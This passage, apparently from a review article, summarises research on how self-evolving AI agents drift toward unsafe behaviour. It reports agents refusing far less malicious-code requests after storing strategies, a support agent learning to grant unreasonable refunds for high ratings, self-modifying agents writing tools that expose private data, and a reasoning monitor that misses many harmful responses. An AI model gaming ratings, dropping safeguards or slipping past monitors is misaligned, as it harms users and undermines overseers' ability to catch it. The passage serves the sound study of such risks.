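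It is less clear that the Absolute Zero models lost any values. They started from base models, which had not been through the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Some of their early "safe" responses may have been failed attempts to comply, and a model that gets better at completing tasks will also get better at completing harmful ones. This improvement is still dangerous, but it needs a different remedy from a lost habit of refusing. A short course of safety training after self-play raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-play.

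*Absolute Zero* also reports an "uh-oh moment". While inventing a difficult program, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". The model's task was to write a program whose output would be hard to work out, and boasting about outwitting people is a common way to introduce a puzzle, so the remark may be less sinister than it sounds. A single example also can't show that self-play caused it. That would require counting such remarks in many samples from before and after training, and checking whether the model also behaved differently.

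### How a frozen model can drift

An agent can drift even if its weights never change, because its behaviour also depends on the text it retrieves. Each stored rule works like an extra instruction whenever the agent retrieves it. MedAgent-Zero, for example, kept rules that led to the right diagnosis, so it could have kept a rule that also made the agent less cautious.

Shao and colleagues had a software agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies over three rounds of fixing bugs. When they then asked it for malicious code, it refused far less often than before, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

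The researchers also gave seven models 40 invented cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a certain response had earned good feedback. In one case, reassurance and deep breathing had satisfied earlier patients, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended them to someone who had been shot. The researchers wrote these histories to be misleading, so the results show that models will follow a bad pattern, but not how often an agent's own experience would contain one.

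In a simulation where the history built up by itself, a customer service agent behaved well for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings.

The table below shows how three of these agents changed and how much a written reminder helped. For agents with memories, the reminder was to treat the memories as references and decide independently, and for agents with a new workflow, it was to consider safety.

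| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies from fixing bugs | Requests for malicious code refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Invented histories | Unsafe choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow for programming | Requests for malicious code refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

A reminder costs almost nothing, but it recovered less than a third of the loss in each case.

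The workflow result can be explained without any change in the model's own tendency to refuse. An automatic search for better programming performance produced a workflow that writes three solutions and selects one. If the selection step always picks a solution over a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts are refusals. If each attempt independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, the system's refusal rate would be 0.363³, or 4.8%, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured.

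Agents that wrote their own tools behaved unsafely in 65.5% of tests. In about half of the unsafe cases the tool was insecure, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. This is weaker evidence of drift because Shao and colleagues don't compare these agents with ones that write new code for every task.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues studied agents that stored experience only from harmless tasks (*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, 2026). All seven models they tested became more likely to carry out harmful requests. With GPT-4o, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a web-browsing test rose from 37% to 51%. Replacing the memories with the same amount of ordinary instructions raised it only to 38%, so the content of the memories mattered more than their length.

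The likely reason is that the memories showed how to complete tasks and never how to decline one. But Zhao and colleagues also read cases in which a safe response had become unsafe. In between 0% and 39% of these cases, depending on the model and test, the memories had mainly helped the agent format its output, and the agent had seemed safe before only because it was failing to do so.

Also storing examples of refusals kept the rate of harmful actions down, but the agents then refused too often and so completed fewer harmless tasks.

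*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools with otherwise identical agents that couldn't. The self-modifying agents completed more of the later tasks (47.2% compared with 35.7%), but they failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged agents failed none. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, so later tasks could expose them by default.

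The zero is misleading because the researchers searched for tests that the unchanged agent would pass and the modified one would fail. Across all the candidate tests, the failure rates were 32% and 24%. This is a fairer comparison, though the search still favoured failures in the modified agents.

Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before its response goes out. With Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% of the harmful responses involving self-made tools, because the reasoning can look innocent when the flaw is in the tool's code. Monitoring also requires access to the reasoning, which some companies hide.

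### Agents that talk only to each other

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of agents can't keep improving, stay isolated from people and remain safe all at once. They rely partly on the data processing inequality, which implies that without outside information, later versions of the agents can't contain more information about human values than the first version did.

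This rules out a gain in safety but allows it to stay constant, since an isolated system could keep a frozen copy of its original model and consult it every round. To conclude that safety declines, Wang and colleagues also assume that behaviour missing from a round's training data becomes less likely. That is plausible, since a set of Python problems contains no harmful requests to refuse, but it makes a decline likely rather than unavoidable.

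The experiments used agents based on Qwen3-8B in two systems, one that changed its weights and one that stored memories. Over 20 rounds, both became easier to manipulate into answering harmful requests and less accurate on a test of common misconceptions. In the weight-changing system, the average harmfulness of responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Accuracy fell faster in the memory system, perhaps because agents summarised and repeated each other's errors. No comparison group trained for as long with human feedback, so the experiments don't show how much of the decline came from isolation.

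Wang and colleagues also describe posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism. This is much weaker evidence, because the agents may have been playing along with a joke, and people set them up and could influence what they posted. Wang and colleagues propose using outside checks, periodically returning to an earlier version, adding fresh human data and deleting old memories, but they don't test these measures.

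Models can also settle into habits within a single conversation. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), copies of the same model debated controversial topics for 20 turns. The debates started out alike but developed a style specific to each model. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, Nemotron mostly agreed with its copy, and Grok kept arguing. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's finding that copies of Claude Opus 4 tended to end up exchanging gratitude and spiritual language, which Anthropic called "spiritual bliss".

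These habits disappear with the conversation unless developers store the transcript or train on it, as AMIE's developers did with its simulated consultations. Pairing different models is one way to weaken the habits. On average, pairing brought the two models' final messages 24% closer together than when each talked to itself. But the models also picked up each other's habits, and Claude Haiku's partners began commenting more on the conversation.

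Drift is not always harmful. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had models talk to themselves for 60 messages and then tested their safety. The conversations changed the models' stated beliefs but increased the share of safe responses, and the "spiritual bliss" conversations led to the most aligned responses.

### Tests and human review

Because drift can go in either direction, developers need to measure it. They can run independent safety tests between rounds and return to an earlier version if the results get worse, though they then lose whatever the agent learned in between. Shao and colleagues' tests, run every ten steps, show that repeated testing can reveal a gradual decline.

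Small tests can miss a problem. The customer service agent faced only ten test questions at a time. If 10% of an agent's responses have become unsafe, a ten-question test will miss the problem 35% of the time, and a 50-question test will miss it 0.5% of the time. Detecting a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 questions. Tests also cover only the qualities that someone thought to test. If developers repeatedly choose versions by their scores on the same questions, those scores become an optimization target too.

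People may notice changes that nobody thought to test for. Bailey and colleagues found flaws in their proposer's theorems by reading them, although a proof checker had verified every proof. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues distinguish between systems in which a person reviews every change, those in which people audit the results of an automatic process, and those with no human review. Nearly all the research they cover is of the second kind. Reviewers who checked only the training score would miss drift, so they have to read what the agent writes.

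Human review is slow and expensive, particularly in medicine, where the reviewers need to be doctors. It is easier with a frozen model, because people can check its new rules before the agent uses them. None of these experiments compares training with and without human review, so there is little evidence of how much drift it would prevent.
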